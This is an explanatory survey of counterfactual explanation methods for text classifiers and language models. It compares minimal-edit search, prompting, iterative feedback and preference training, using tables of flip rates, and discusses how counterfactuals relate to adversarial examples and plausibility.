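Some labels depend on combinations of words. One of Gilo and Markovitch's counterfactuals changes "never dull" to "never entertaining". Changing "never" to "always" would presumably work too, but making both changes gives "always entertaining", which is positive again. A method that hides both words and fills each gap separately could make this mistake. Later edits can also undo an earlier success. In one example from *iFlip*, the third round of editing reversed the flip from the second.

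When the evidence is spread over several words, a search that changes one word at a time has to keep going after edits that don't flip the label. TIGTEC's queue allows this. MiCE avoids the problem by hiding many words at once, but its edits are larger.

Flipping the label with one edit can also leave the text contradictory. In "the film was good, and I would see it again", changing "good" to "bad" may be enough to flip the classifier's label, but the result is "the film was bad, and I would see it again". Only one word in ten has changed, so the text stays very close to the original, and each half is fluent by itself. A second edit, to "I would never see it again", makes the review coherent but takes it farther from the original, and a search that stops at the first flip won't make that edit.

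Editing only a few positions can expose a shortcut that the classifier uses. Ross and colleagues describe a film review that praised the acting and the characters and ended with "7/10". When MiCE changed the score to "4/10", the classifier switched to negative, even though the rest of the review was still full of praise. This revealed that the classifier relied heavily on numerical scores. In 902 reviews that MiCE had flipped by changing at most 5 percent of the text, scores such as "10/10" and "8/10" were among the words it removed unusually often to make reviews negative. Editing the praise as well would have made the film review more plausible but hidden the shortcut.

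A text can have several close counterfactuals. On 76 film reviews, edits by people and by MiCE were similar in size, averaging 0.149 and 0.179, but MiCE changed only 30 percent of the words that people had changed.

### Hiding parts of a prompt

In *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026) apply the idea to systems that write text. They ask which parts of a prompt cause the output to have some property, such as toxicity. A separate classifier scores the output, so the generator and classifier together act like a single classifier of prompts.

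The experiments search for explanations only by replacing words or whole sentences with underscores, although the framework would also permit deletions or synonyms. Because no new text replaces the underscores, an explanation shows which words mattered but not what to write instead.

The same prompt can produce different outputs, so one changed output proves little. Goethals and colleagues therefore run each prompt several times and combine the scores into one number $A$, such as an average or the share of toxic outputs. A set of words $E$ explains the behaviour of prompt $x$ if

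$$A(x) > \tau \quad \text{and} \quad A(x \setminus E) < \tau$$

where $x \setminus E$ is the prompt with those words hidden and $\tau$ is a threshold that the user chooses. No smaller part of $E$ may be enough by itself, which is the stricter kind of minimality that MiCE doesn't check. The algorithm tests single words first, then combinations.

GPT-2 wrote mostly negative stories when asked to "Create a horrible short story about a dog". Removing "horrible" moved the average sentiment over 100 runs from negative to positive. Many of the stories were still negative, so a user who wanted almost no negative stories would have needed a different explanation, and might not have found one.

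With few runs, chance can produce false explanations. In one experiment, two language models wrote articles from news headlines, and a word counted as an explanation if hiding it left fewer than five of ten articles classified as right-leaning. Suppose a ten-word headline leads to right-leaning articles 60 percent of the time and no single word has any effect. Each word then has a 17 percent chance of being counted as an explanation, so the chance of at least one false explanation is about 84 percent.

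The underscores may have an effect of their own. For the headline "RFK Jr. challenges Trump to debate after 'Democrat plant' accusation", hiding the word "to" cut one model's right-leaning articles from eight in ten to one in ten. A drop that large is unlikely to be chance, but it's hard to believe that "to" carries a political leaning. Adding an underscore to the headline without hiding any words would be a useful control.

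The results are more convincing in aggregate. Goethals and colleagues took the 20 words that appeared in explanations most often relative to their frequency in the headlines, and picked 100 new headlines that contained many of them. Of the articles the model wrote from these headlines, 49.8 percent were right-leaning, compared with 38.3 percent for random headlines. The two groups of headlines may differ in topic, but replacing the 20 words with synonyms kept the topics the same and lowered the share to 31.4 percent.

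The method finds no counterfactual when a model behaves the same way whatever the prompt. Goethals and colleagues consider this informative too, because it suggests that the system, not the wording, causes the behavior. However, their search stops after 60 seconds, so for a long prompt an empty result may only mean that the search ran out of time.

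## Can a large language model keep its own edits small?

Instead of using penalties, candidate sets or hidden words, a user could ask a large language model to flip the label of "the film was good" while changing as little as possible. The model will probably write "the film was bad", which is fluent and close to the original. But the instruction contains no information about where the classifier's label changes. The model lacks this information in different ways when it explains another classifier and when it explains its own decisions.

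### Explaining another classifier by prompting

FIZLE, a 2024 method, relies entirely on prompting. Its simple version prompts a language model for a counterfactual in one step, while its guided version first prompts for the important words and then for a minimal edit to some of them. McAleese and Keane ran both versions with GPT-4-Turbo in their 2024 comparison of five methods. They used 1,000 film-review sentences, which a BERT classifier labelled positive or negative, and 1,000 question-sentence pairs, for which BERT predicted whether the sentence answers the question. Polyjuice, a fine-tuned GPT-2, was trained on pairs of sentences and their counterfactuals and takes a code for the kind of change, such as "negation".

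| Method | Sentiment: flipped | Sentiment: similarity | Question pairs: flipped | Question pairs: similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | 63% | 0.86 | 88% | 0.92 |
| CLOSS | 96% | 0.75 | 99% | 0.95 |
| Polyjuice | 35% | 0.53 | 39% | 0.69 |
| FIZLE, simple | 88% | 0.70 | 42% | 0.77 |
| FIZLE, guided | 85% | 0.72 | 26% | 0.85 |

On sentiment, the simple prompt came within eight points of CLOSS without access to the classifier, and its sentences were more fluent (median perplexity 277 versus 489). GPT-4-Turbo and BERT presumably treat the same words as positive, so GPT-4-Turbo could predict BERT's output.

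On question pairs, the prompts did much worse than CLOSS on both validity and closeness. The guided prompt kept more of the original than the simple one but flipped fewer labels. Its similarity of 0.85 is less impressive because the average includes the 74 percent of edits that failed, many of which may have been close to the original only because they changed too little.

CLOSS could be ahead because it uses the classifier's gradients to help find which tokens matter, or because it tests many edits. Later experiments help separate these explanations, because in some the prompt identifies the important words and in others the prompted model gets more attempts.

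### Important words or more attempts?

*Guiding LLMs to Generate High-Fidelity and High-Quality Counterfactual Explanations for Text Classification* (Nguyen, Seifert and Schlötterer, 2025) tests both kinds of help. In the first, a gradient-based method picks the 25 percent of words that most influence the classifier, and the prompt lists them. In the second, the language model writes several candidates, the classifier labels them, and a program keeps the one closest to the original text among those with the target label. If no candidate has that label, the program returns the closest one overall.

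They explained BERT classifiers on film reviews and on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. The table gives their results for Llama 3.1 8B, with one worked example in the prompt. The program chose from five candidates for each review and ten for each sentence pair.

| Method | Reviews: flipped | Reviews: token edits | Sentence pairs: flipped | Sentence pairs: token edits |
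|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 93% | 46.2 | 45% | 5.3 |
| Important words in the prompt | 94% | 45.4 | 40% | 4.4 |
| Closest valid candidate | 99% | 34.6 | 84% | 3.7 |
| Both | 100% | 32.7 | 73% | 3.3 |
| MiCE | 100% | 38.5 | 85% | 5.6 |

Choosing among candidates improved both validity and closeness, and nearly matched MiCE's flip rate without training an editor. Listing the important words, with or without candidate selection, made edits to sentence pairs smaller but lowered the flip rate. Llama did follow the list. The share of important words that the models changed in sentence pairs rose from 0–40 percent to 70–75 percent, but the replacements often had no effect. In two failed edits, Llama 2 changed "standing" to "stands" and GPT-4o-mini changed "look" to "glance". Nguyen and colleagues add that the words behind the current label are not necessarily the ones to change to get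 a different label.

With ten attempts per sentence pair, at least one succeeded 84 percent of the time. If each attempt had an independent 45 percent chance of success, that figure would be 99.7 percent. The failures must therefore be concentrated on certain texts, for which Llama keeps proposing edits that don't work, so more attempts can't fix all of them.

Another experiment tested how much the prompted models rely on their own predictions of the label. Nguyen and colleagues trained a logistic regression classifier on film reviews with the labels swapped, so it was right only 17 percent of the time. The prompts included an example with the swapped labels. With important words in the prompt, Llama 3.1's flip rate fell from 94 percent for the BERT classifier to 28 percent for the swapped one. With candidate selection, it fell from 99 to 76 percent. The change from BERT to logistic regression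 may account for part of the drop. But candidate selection probably held up better because it tests each edit on the classifier and doesn't depend on the language model inferring that the labels are swapped.

### Repeated attempts with feedback

iFlip, which Wang and colleagues introduced in January 2026, makes the attempts one after another. A language model proposes a counterfactual and the explained classifier labels it. If the label is wrong, the model tries again with feedback on its last attempt. The feedback can be the classifier's confidence, a list of influential words, or a written critique by the language model itself. The process stops at the first success or after a fixed number of rounds.

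Across three language models and three datasets, iFlip's flip rate was on average 78.8 percent higher in relative terms than that of three prompting methods, including FIZLE and the important-words prompt of Nguyen and colleagues. Its edited texts were 4.95 percent less similar to the originals, as measured by sentence embeddings.

These averages combine tasks with very different results. With Llama 3.3 70B and written feedback, iFlip beat FIZLE on film reviews in both flip rate (99.6 against 92.4 percent) and similarity (0.895 against 0.868). On news articles with four possible topics, iFlip had a much higher flip rate (90.0 against 41.6 percent) but lower similarity (0.53 against 0.71). Turning a sports story into a business story probably requires more changes than reversing an opinion. Failed edits that barely changed the article may also have inflated FIZLE's similarity.

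Most of iFlip's gain in validity seems to come from trying again rather than from the content of the feedback. The next table gives flip rates for OLMo2-7B, the smallest of the three models.

| Method | Film reviews | News topics | SNLI, first sentence edited | SNLI, second sentence edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIZLE, one attempt | 58.5% | 30.8% | 30.5% | 40.4% |
| iFlip, no feedback | 96.4% | 74.2% | 50.8% | 77.8% |
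| iFlip, random words as feedback | 97.0% | 79.4% | 67.2% | 76.4% |
| iFlip, influential words (SHAP) | 96.8% | 80.2% | 58.7% | 76.0% |
| iFlip, written feedback | 98.4% | 73.5% | 63.8% | 77.0% |

Without feedback, the classifier still decides when to stop, and this alone gives most of the improvement over FIZLE, though some of it may come from iFlip's different prompt. Naming random words worked about as well as naming influential ones. Wang and colleagues found that naming the most influential words instead of the least influential changed the flip rate by only about 1 percent but made the edits 11 percent smaller. Word importance therefore seems to help a language model more with closeness than with validity, as it did in FIZLE's guided prompt on question pairs.

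### Explaining its own decisions

A model might seem to have an advantage in explaining its own prediction, since it is also the classifier. To test its explanation, a researcher asks the model for a prediction, then for an edited text that would change it, and gives the edited text back to the same model in a new conversation.

A model's edits can appear more successful if it still sees the earlier exchange when it solves the edited problem. In *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) tested seven open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters on six datasets, with and without that exchange in view. For GSM8K, a dataset of school mathematics problems, the models had to edit each problem so that their own answer would rise by a given amount between 1 and 10. When they solved the edited problems in a new conversation, they reached the target for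 at most 13 percent of them. With the earlier exchange in view, Gemma 2 27B's success rate rose from 6 to 85 percent and Mistral Small's from 0 to 86 percent, probably because the models repeated the target number they could see.

One of these problems involves a box that starts with 2 pounds of jelly beans. Brownies triple the weight, the sender adds 2 more pounds of jelly beans, and gummy worms double the total, which gives 16 pounds. Asked to make the answer 25, Llama 3.1 70B changed the first 2 pounds to 3. The correct answer is then 22, and Llama itself answered 26. Changing the 2 to 3.5 would have been just as small an edit and would have given 25.

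Validity was much higher on film-review sentences. Six of the seven models flipped their own label between 84 and 99 percent of the time, but their successful edits were large, with an average edit distance of 42 to 76 percent of the longer text. The study's basic prompt didn't ask for small changes. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues also tried asking the models to name the reasons for their prediction and alter only those, with inconsistent results. On hypothetical decisions such as whether to grant a loan, the approach cut Llama 3.3 70B's average edit distance from 30 to 11 percent, but validity fell from 90 to 47 percent. On film-review sentences, the same model's validity fell from 94 to 83 percent and its edits became larger.

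### What happens when the model is told to make minimal edits

In the house-price experiment at the start of this article, o3 often proposed the largest house available. In a second condition, Mayne and colleagues told seven models to make the smallest edit that would flip their prediction and explained exactly how they would measure the edit's size. The models also used age and education to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, and four measurements to predict whether a patient had heart disease.

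The edits became much smaller, but most were no longer valid. Average validity fell from 97 to 36 percent on the income task, and Llama 3.3 70B's fell from 100 to 15 percent on house prices. o3's validity fell to around 40 percent, although its valid edits overshot the nearest counterfactual by only 1 or 2 percent of the span of the data. Averaged over all models and tasks, the share of edits that exactly matched a nearest counterfactual rose from 2.9 to 14.9 percent, and no model exceeded 32 percent on any task. Llama's results were similar across twenty wordings of each prompt.

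Mayne and colleagues tested three possible causes:

- The model's predictions might vary too much for the task to have a stable answer. They reworded the income question 50 times, and 91 percent of Llama's failed edits failed under every wording.
- The model might be unable to work out which edit is smaller. Given four houses, o3 picked the one nearest to the original every time, and two DeepSeek reasoning models did so at least 98 percent of the time. The other four models managed only 58 to 72 percent.
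- The model might not predict its own behaviour. In 30 reasoning transcripts from DeepSeek-R1 70B, it compared distances but never asked whether it would itself change its answer. It often wrote as though some other model were making the prediction.

The third cause is the most convincing for the reasoning models. However, telling DeepSeek to predict its own answer for each candidate raised validity only from 21.4 to 23.3 percent and made the valid edits slightly less minimal. The gain was small because its predictions were often wrong.

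### Larger and newer models

Results from Kalyvas and colleagues in September 2026 look better at first. They tested ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on film reviews and on sentence pairs similar to those in SNLI. Every prompt asked for minimal changes. In the rationale-guided version, the model first listed the words behind its prediction and then changed only some of them. The table gives film-review results for some of the models, with closeness measured by edit distance.

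| Model | Plain prompt: flipped | Plain prompt: closeness | Rationale-guided: flipped | Rationale-guided: closeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 3.0% | 0.50 | 3.5% | 0.83 |
| Llama 8B | 79.9% | 0.70 | 93.5% | 0.86 |
| Llama 70B | 82.4% | 0.88 | 89.4% | 0.92 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 16.6% | 0.61 | 11.6% | 0.79 |
| Qwen 14B | 80.9% | 0.81 | 73.9% | 0.82 |
| Qwen 72B | 94.0% | 0.78 | 82.9% | 0.89 |

Across all the experiments, each doubling of model size was associated with an increase of about 12 percentage points in the flip rate but only 0.014 in closeness. Llama 1B changed half of the text with the plain prompt and still almost never flipped its own label, so larger edits don't help if the model can't find the right words.

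Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that the rationale-guided prompt gives closer edits but somewhat lower validity, though their full results are more mixed. The flip rate was higher than with the plain prompt in 11 of 20 combinations of model and task and lower in nine, including all six with Qwen models of 14 billion parameters or more. Choosing the words first may help a weaker model focus, but may prevent a stronger one from making other necessary changes.

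These high flip rates seem to contradict Mayne and colleagues, who found no clear link between a model's general ability and its success. The tasks probably explain much of the difference. A model can reverse an opinion without knowing exactly where its label changes, because "bad" is far on the negative side. For house prices, the nearest counterfactual lies right at the point where the prediction changes, so a slightly smaller edit fails. Kalyvas and colleagues also had no way to find the nearest counterfactual for a film review. A closeness of 0.78 means the edits amount to about a fifth of the text, and a much smaller edit might have worked.

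A test on medical questions from the same month gave much worse results. Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, gave six models, including MiniMax M2.5 and GLM-4.7 Flash, 150 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each model had to make the smallest plausible change to the case that would make a specified different answer correct. Of 900 attempts, 228 (25 percent) were valid. MedGemma 27B, a model trained for medicine, succeeded 63 percent of the time, while the other five averaged about 18 percent.

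In one success, MedGemma doubled a patient's weight from 50 to 100 kilograms, which doubled the correct dose of heparin. In one failure, GPT-4o-mini changed the sex of a patient with an inflamed bowel, and its answer stayed the same. The 25 percent figure is not directly comparable with the flip rates above, because a language model also had to judge each edit plausible and limited in scope. The target was the first answer option that differed from the model's own answer, so some targets may have been impossible to reach with a small edit.

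### Training a model to make small, valid edits

*Macro* (May 2026) moves the closeness requirement from the prompt into training. For each text, the model first writes several counterfactuals of its own prediction, and a program gives each of them three scores:

- The flip score is 1 if the model gives the candidate the target label and 0 otherwise.
- The augmentation score uses logits. For a successful candidate, it rises with the target label's lead over the old label. For a failed one, it rises with the drop in the old label's logit. A function that maps any number to between 0 and 1 keeps it on the same scale as the flip score.
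- The edit score is 1 minus the edit distance divided by the length of the original. It can be negative if the new text is much longer.

The total is a weighted sum. The table shows an example for "the film was good", where the target label is negative, the weights are equal, the logits are invented and edits are counted in words.

| Candidate | Flip | Augmentation | Edit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
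| the film was bad | 1 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 2.63 |
| I hated every minute | 1 | 0.98 | 0 | 1.98 |
| the film was good (a copy) | 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 1.50 |
| the film was fine | 0 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 1.48 |

The program pairs the candidate that has the highest total, as the preferred text, with the one that has the lowest, as the rejected text. If the model has copied the original, the program rejects the copy instead, because the copy's perfect edit score could otherwise keep its total above the lowest. In this example, "the film was bad" is preferred to the copy, although "the film was fine" has a slightly lower total than the copy. The program drops any text for which no candidate reached the target, so the training data leave out the hardest cases.

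The model then learns from these pairs by direct preference optimisation, which minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred candidate, $y_l$ is the rejected one, $\pi$ is the model in training, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy made before training. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how far the model may move from the frozen copy. The loss falls as the preferred candidate's probability, relative to the frozen copy, grows compared with the rejected candidate's.

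The experiments covered four Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models of 4 to 12 billion parameters, seven languages, and two tasks in which the model sorts sentences by topic. The baseline was a prompt with one worked example that told the untrained model to find the important words and replace them. Over this baseline, Macro achieved average relative gains of 12.55 percent in validity and 3.13 percent in similarity. Averaged over the four models and two tasks, the flip rate rose from about 63 to 69 percent, so nearly a third of the counterfactuals still failed to change the label. Any new label counted as a flip, even if it wasn't the target.

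Macro, which also learns from rejected examples, beat training on the preferred texts alone by only 1.3 percent on validity and 3.5 percent on similarity. The rejected examples mattered more for copying. Macro cut the rate at which models returned the original unchanged by 58 percent, compared with 20 percent for training on preferred texts alone.

The training also changes the model being explained, which complicates calling the results self-explanations. Accuracy on the original classification tasks held up, which suggests that the model's decisions didn't change much overall. But decisions on individual texts can change without affecting accuracy, so a user should explain the trained model's predictions and not assume that the explanations also apply to the original model.

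### Does the trade-off belong to the task or the method?

The definition of a counterfactual doesn't require a trade-off between validity and closeness. If any valid counterfactual exists, the nearest one is both valid and as close as possible, and Mayne and colleagues' exhaustive search could find it for every house.

When a model has to estimate where its label changes, there is a trade-off between keeping the edit small and making sure it changes the label. Suppose the model estimates that its prediction for a house would change at 4,000 square feet, and its estimates are typically off by 500 in either direction. If the errors are normally distributed, proposing 4,000 works half the time. Proposing 5,000 works about 98 percent of the time but overshoots by about 1,000 on average, and proposing 3,500 works only 16 percent of the time. An instruction to make minimal edits moves the proposal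 closer to the original without improving the estimate. If the model could test its proposals, it could start at 4,000 and get close to the true point within a few tests.

*Macro* attributes the trade-off to imperfect methods, mainly prompts that don't enforce small edits. The gains in both measures partly support this. But for Qwen 3 8B, removing the flip score lowered validity by 11.65 points and made the edits smaller, while removing the edit score raised validity and made the edits much larger. The weights on the scores therefore act much like λ in a similarity penalty. Training made better compromises available, but the user still has to choose one. The experiments also didn't identify the nearest counterfactual, so they can't show how much smaller the edits could be.

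Two papers try to improve this estimate. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) trains models to state how their answer would change if a cue, such as a hint, were removed from the input. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) shows a model a transcript of its own behaviour and trains it to predict whether a given change would have altered that behaviour. The training data comes from a much more capable model, so any improvement may partly come from copying that model's judgement. A model that accurately predicted its own behaviour could reject a failing edit before proposing it, which DeepSeek could not do in the house-price experiment.

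For a single text, though, running the edited version through the model shows whether the edit works, so there is no need to rely on such predictions. A program can ask for several small edits, test each in a new conversation and return the closest one that works, as Nguyen and colleagues did for BERT. This takes more queries, and it still fails if the model never proposes a working edit. If the trend with size in Kalyvas and colleagues' results continues, better models should propose one more often. None of the experiments described here included the strongest models of late 2026, so it is unknown how well those models would do with one attempt and no testing.

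## Does a close and valid counterfactual show how the classifier decides?

Running an edited text through the classifier shows whether the edit changes the label, but not whether it does so for a sensible reason. The smallest successful edit may exploit a quirk of the classifier. Adversarial examples do the same, and researchers disagree about how they differ from counterfactual explanations.

### Is a counterfactual an adversarial example?

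Counterfactuals and adversarial examples can come from the same calculation, which looks for the nearest input that gets a different output. Wachter and colleagues called an adversarial example "a counterfactual by a different name", but they noted that adversarial examples usually change many variables slightly and often don't describe a possible world.

Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, reject both distinctions. Changing a single pixel is often enough to fool an image classifier, so a change can be sparse and still adversarial. Adversarial images can also occur in the real world, since they still work after being printed and photographed. Browne and Swift argue that the difference lies in what the changed features mean to people. A loan applicant understands "income" but can't use the redness of one pixel. They class characters with pixels as raw data. By that standard,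 changing "good" to "bad" can explain a decision, but changing the last letter of "mood" to a capital P can't.

Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, argues that an adversarial example must by definition be misclassified, whereas a counterfactual may or may not be. A classifier that is always right therefore has no adversarial examples, but it still has counterfactuals, since some nearest input belongs to another class. If a classifier correctly labels "the film was bad" negative, that text is a counterfactual of "the film was good" but not an adversarial example. If it wrongly labels "the movie was good" negative, that text can be both.

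Freiesleben's second, less important difference between adversarial examples and counterfactuals is how close they must be to the original text. An attacker only needs a text that is close enough, but a counterfactual has to be the closest one that changes the label, or irrelevant changes will look like causes. For example, if changing "the film was good" to "the film was bad" flips the label, the counterfactual "the movie was bad" wrongly suggests that replacing "film" with "movie" mattered too.

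Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, compared the methods mathematically. For a classifier with a linear score $f(x) = w^{\top}x + b$, the smallest change that reaches a target score $s$ is

$$\delta = \frac{s - f(x)}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

The method of Wachter and colleagues gives this change with a suitable penalty weight. So does DeepFool, an adversarial attack, when the target is the decision boundary. In the earlier two-number embedding space, "good" was at (2, 2) and the label turned negative when twice the first number plus the second fell below 3. Both methods would move "good" by (−1.2, −0.6) to (0.8, 1.4), exactly on the boundary.

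Pawelczyk and colleagues also ran the methods on tabular data about incomes and defendants, and compared how much each method changed each feature. Rank correlations between counterfactual and adversarial methods of the same family were between 0.90 and 1.00. For a neural network that predicted income, correlations between methods of different families were only 0.63 to 0.74. A method's output therefore seems to depend more on whether it searches by gradient or with a generative model than on whether it was designed to explain or to attack. These experiments didn't include text.

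Freiesleben's definition is the most useful for text because anyone can apply it by reading the edited text and labelling it. The edit is an ordinary counterfactual if the reader's label matches the classifier's; otherwise it has exposed an error by the classifier. But a text such as "the film was purple" may have no correct label.

Image researchers still faced this problem in October 2026. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) reports that two established methods flipped most labels through faint, low-contrast changes, so they scored poorly on a measure of non-adversarial flips. A third method scored well on that measure but often produced masks and textures unlike any real face.

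### What a single edit proves

An edit that exploits a quirk still shows something true about the classifier. Browne and Swift make this point about a hiring decision that would have been different for an applicant of another race or gender. The counterfactual explains the decision, even if it only gives people a reason to disregard that decision.

How useful such a fact is depends on who receives it. Suppose a program rejects a job application, and the nearest counterfactual replaces "led a team" with "headed a team". This shows an engineer a bug and gives the applicant grounds to contest the decision, but it doesn't tell the applicant which qualifications were missing.

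Pope and Fern found several such quirks when they read CLOSS's edits. One review calls a plot "ingenious", praises the supporting actors as "excellent" and describes the programme as "one of the best Columbo episodes ever". Changing "best" to "worst" flipped BERT's label, although the rest of the review was still positive. Pope and Fern write that the classifiers may react to a few sentiment words and ignore most of the text.

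The flip alone doesn't show that the classifier ignored the rest of the text. Suppose one classifier adds up word scores, with 2 for "best", 1.5 each for "ingenious" and "excellent", and −6 for "worst". Changing "best" to "worst" moves the total from 5 to −3. A second classifier gives the same scores to "best" and "worst" but ignores every other word, so its total moves from 2 to −6 and its label also flips. Adding three more phrases of praise, each worth 1.5 to the first classifier, would raise the first classifier's total to 1.5 but leave the second's at −6.

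Other edits by CLOSS were harder to interpret. It flipped the label of a very positive review by changing "this underrated movie" to "thisecrated movie". The cause may have been the loss of "underrated" or the fragment "ecrated", which resembles the end of "desecrated". The effect of the "lovedoo" edit described earlier is even less clear, because CLOSS also changed "wonderful" to "dreadful" in the same review. Sometimes two changes seemed to work only together, as when "Excellent documentary" became "Very pathetic".

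On the task of judging whether a passage answers a question, the edits suggested that the classifiers relied on words the two shared. After CLOSS changed "last sermon" to "new sermon", the classifier no longer judged that a passage about Luther's last sermon answered the question. In another case, CLOSS replaced "commentators" with "agreements" in a question about a Super Bowl broadcast. The new question was nonsensical, but the classifier now decided that the passage, which contained the word "agreement", answered it.

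| Edit | What the flip establishes | How to test a broader claim |
|---|---|---|
| "best" to "worst" | "Worst" outweighs the remaining praise in this review | Add or remove praise and compare the scores |
| "this underrated" to "thisecrated" | Losing the word, gaining the fragment, or both together flips the label | Delete "underrated" and add nothing |
| "last" to "new" | Changing this word in the question is enough to flip the label | Use "final", which keeps the meaning but removes the shared word |
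| "commentators" to "agreements" | A nonsensical question can pass as answered | Add shared words to many unrelated pairs |

Pope and Fern chose these examples to illustrate patterns, so the examples don't show how common each pattern is. *UNMASK* (2026) tests suspected shortcuts more systematically. One is a word like "always" in one sentence of a pair and a word like "never" in the other. In the data, 83 percent of pairs with this pattern were contradictions, so a classifier could learn to look for the pattern instead of the contradiction. *UNMASK* rewrites a pair to remove the pattern but keep the contradiction. If the classifier then changes its answer, it was relying on the wording. Unlike an ordinary counterfactual, this edit is meant to preserve the correct label.

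### A test with central-bank texts

Dobiczek, Altmeyer and Liem (2025), in *Natural Language Counterfactual Explanations in Financial Text Classification*, tested whether small edits also read well to specialists. They used sentences from speeches, minutes and press conferences of the US Federal Reserve's policy committee. A RoBERTa classifier labelled each sentence hawkish (favouring tighter monetary policy), dovish (favouring looser policy) or neutral. They then gave each of the 494 test sentences a random new target label.

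Dobiczek and colleagues compared the infilling method RELITC and the rewriting method Polyjuice with PPLM, which steers GPT-2 toward the target label as it generates text. Each method had up to five attempts per sentence. They kept the text with the highest classifier score for the target label, or a random attempt if none had succeeded.

Native English speakers rated the fluency of the edits to 100 sentences from 1 to 5, and each edit received five ratings. Central-bank employees rated both fluency and plausibility, but only for the edits to five sentences. A plausible edit had to resemble real central-bank text, express the target stance and use words that suited the subject.

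| Generator | Edit distance | Flipped to target | Perplexity | Fluency, lay | Fluency, expert | Plausibility, expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RELITC | 0.14 | 74% | 101 | 3.43 | 3.90 | 2.12 |
| Polyjuice | 0.31 | 34% | 91 | 3.40 | 3.45 | 2.45 |
| PPLM | 0.69 | 51% | 37 | 2.86 | 2.26 | 1.83 |

RELITC made the smallest edits and flipped the most labels. PPLM had by far the best perplexity, but both groups rated its text the least fluent, which is further evidence that perplexity is a poor substitute for human ratings.

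Experts' fluency ratings fell as edit distance rose, with a correlation of −0.56. Dobiczek and colleagues conclude that evaluators prefer methods that change little. However, this correlation comes from edits of only five sentences, and the correlation in the larger lay sample was −0.21. PPLM may also account for much of the experts' correlation, because it made the largest edits and often stopped mid-sentence at its length limit, and raters had instructions to mark down unfinished sentences. Lay raters found RELITC and Polyjuice equally fluent, although Polyjuice's edits were more than twice as large.

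Experts didn't find RELITC's small edits especially plausible. In one sentence, it replaced "the expansion in economic activity is still robust" with "the impact of the response is still robust". The new phrase is grammatical, but the experts couldn't tell what it meant for policy. They often criticised RELITC for misusing technical terms, and Polyjuice mostly for irrelevant changes. With only five sentences, Polyjuice's lead of 0.33 points in plausibility could easily be due to chance. The low scores of all three methods are more informative, since a score of 3 meant several mistakes but the right sentiment.

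### Plausibility against faithfulness

Improving the writing wouldn't necessarily make the explanations more faithful, meaning that they reflect how the classifier decides. *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (2023) defines the difference in terms of probability distributions. A plausible counterfactual could have come from the real data of the target class:

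$$x' \sim p(x \mid y')$$

A faithful one could have come from what the classifier has learned about that class:

$$x' \sim p_\theta(x \mid y')$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the classifier's parameters. If the classifier has learned a shortcut, the two distributions differ.

Suppose the wording agrees with the score in every real review, as in "the film was good, 8/10". A classifier that uses only the adjective and one that uses only the score would then both label every real review correctly.

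| Edited review | Label from the adjective reader | Label from the score reader |
|---|---|---|
| the film was bad, 3/10 | negative | negative |
| the film was bad, 8/10 | negative | positive |
| the film was good, 3/10 | positive | negative |

The first edit is the only plausible one, but it flips both classifiers, so it can't show which one is in use. Either of the other two edits would show this, but each produces a review that contradicts itself. A method that accepts only realistic reviews therefore can't distinguish these classifiers.

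*Convex Density Constraints for Computing Plausible Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) proves a general version of this result. If a method accepts only texts that are sufficiently typical of the target class, and the classifier labels all such texts correctly, the counterfactual doesn't depend on the classifier, and the search could skip checking the label. Real classifiers make mistakes, so the check still matters in practice, but a plausibility rule can exclude the texts that would reveal those mistakes.

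Dobiczek and colleagues ran into this problem when they gave a stronger generator, GPT-4o, examples of both classes and asked it to flip the label with at most five changes. On 25 sentences, it succeeded 88 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for RELITC. Its edit distance was 0.29, against RELITC's 0.13, and its sentences seemed the best written. In one, it changed risks "weighted toward rising inflation" to risks that "were balanced", as an economist might to make a hawkish sentence neutral.

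GPT-4o had no information about the classifier, and Dobiczek and colleagues think its edits probably reflect its own biases instead of explaining the classifier. But it scored highest on their automatic measure of faithfulness, at 0.36 against 0.32 for RELITC. They say this is because the measure depends heavily on whether the label flips.

An edit by GPT-4o that flips the classifier's label gives some information about the classifier, but often not much. It shows that the classifier gives one rewritten sentence the target label, as most competent classifiers would. One could check this by running the same edit on several other classifiers. If their labels all flip too, the edit reveals little about how this classifier differs from them.

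Larger edits also leave more possible explanations for the flip. If an edit changes five words, any of 31 combinations of changes might have been enough, and a program would have to test them to find out which.

### The case for larger edits

*NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) argues that minimal edits are often unrealistic and too simple. In one example, a review calls a film a "loose collection of unintelligible analogies and ill-conceived plot devices". A minimal edit makes the review positive by praising the film's "intelligible analogies", which is an odd compliment. The paper's method instead wrote that the plot devices and analogies "work well enough to keep the movie from being a total bore".

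The method keeps the subject of a review without keeping its exact wording. It extracts words for the main concepts, such as "movie" and "analogies", and has a language model trained on reviews of the opposite sentiment write a text around them. The search maximises

$$\log p(x') - \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{m} (1 - C_j)$$

where $C_j$ is 1 if the new text contains concept $j$ and 0 otherwise. A large λ makes it costly to leave a concept out, but the model can change everything else.

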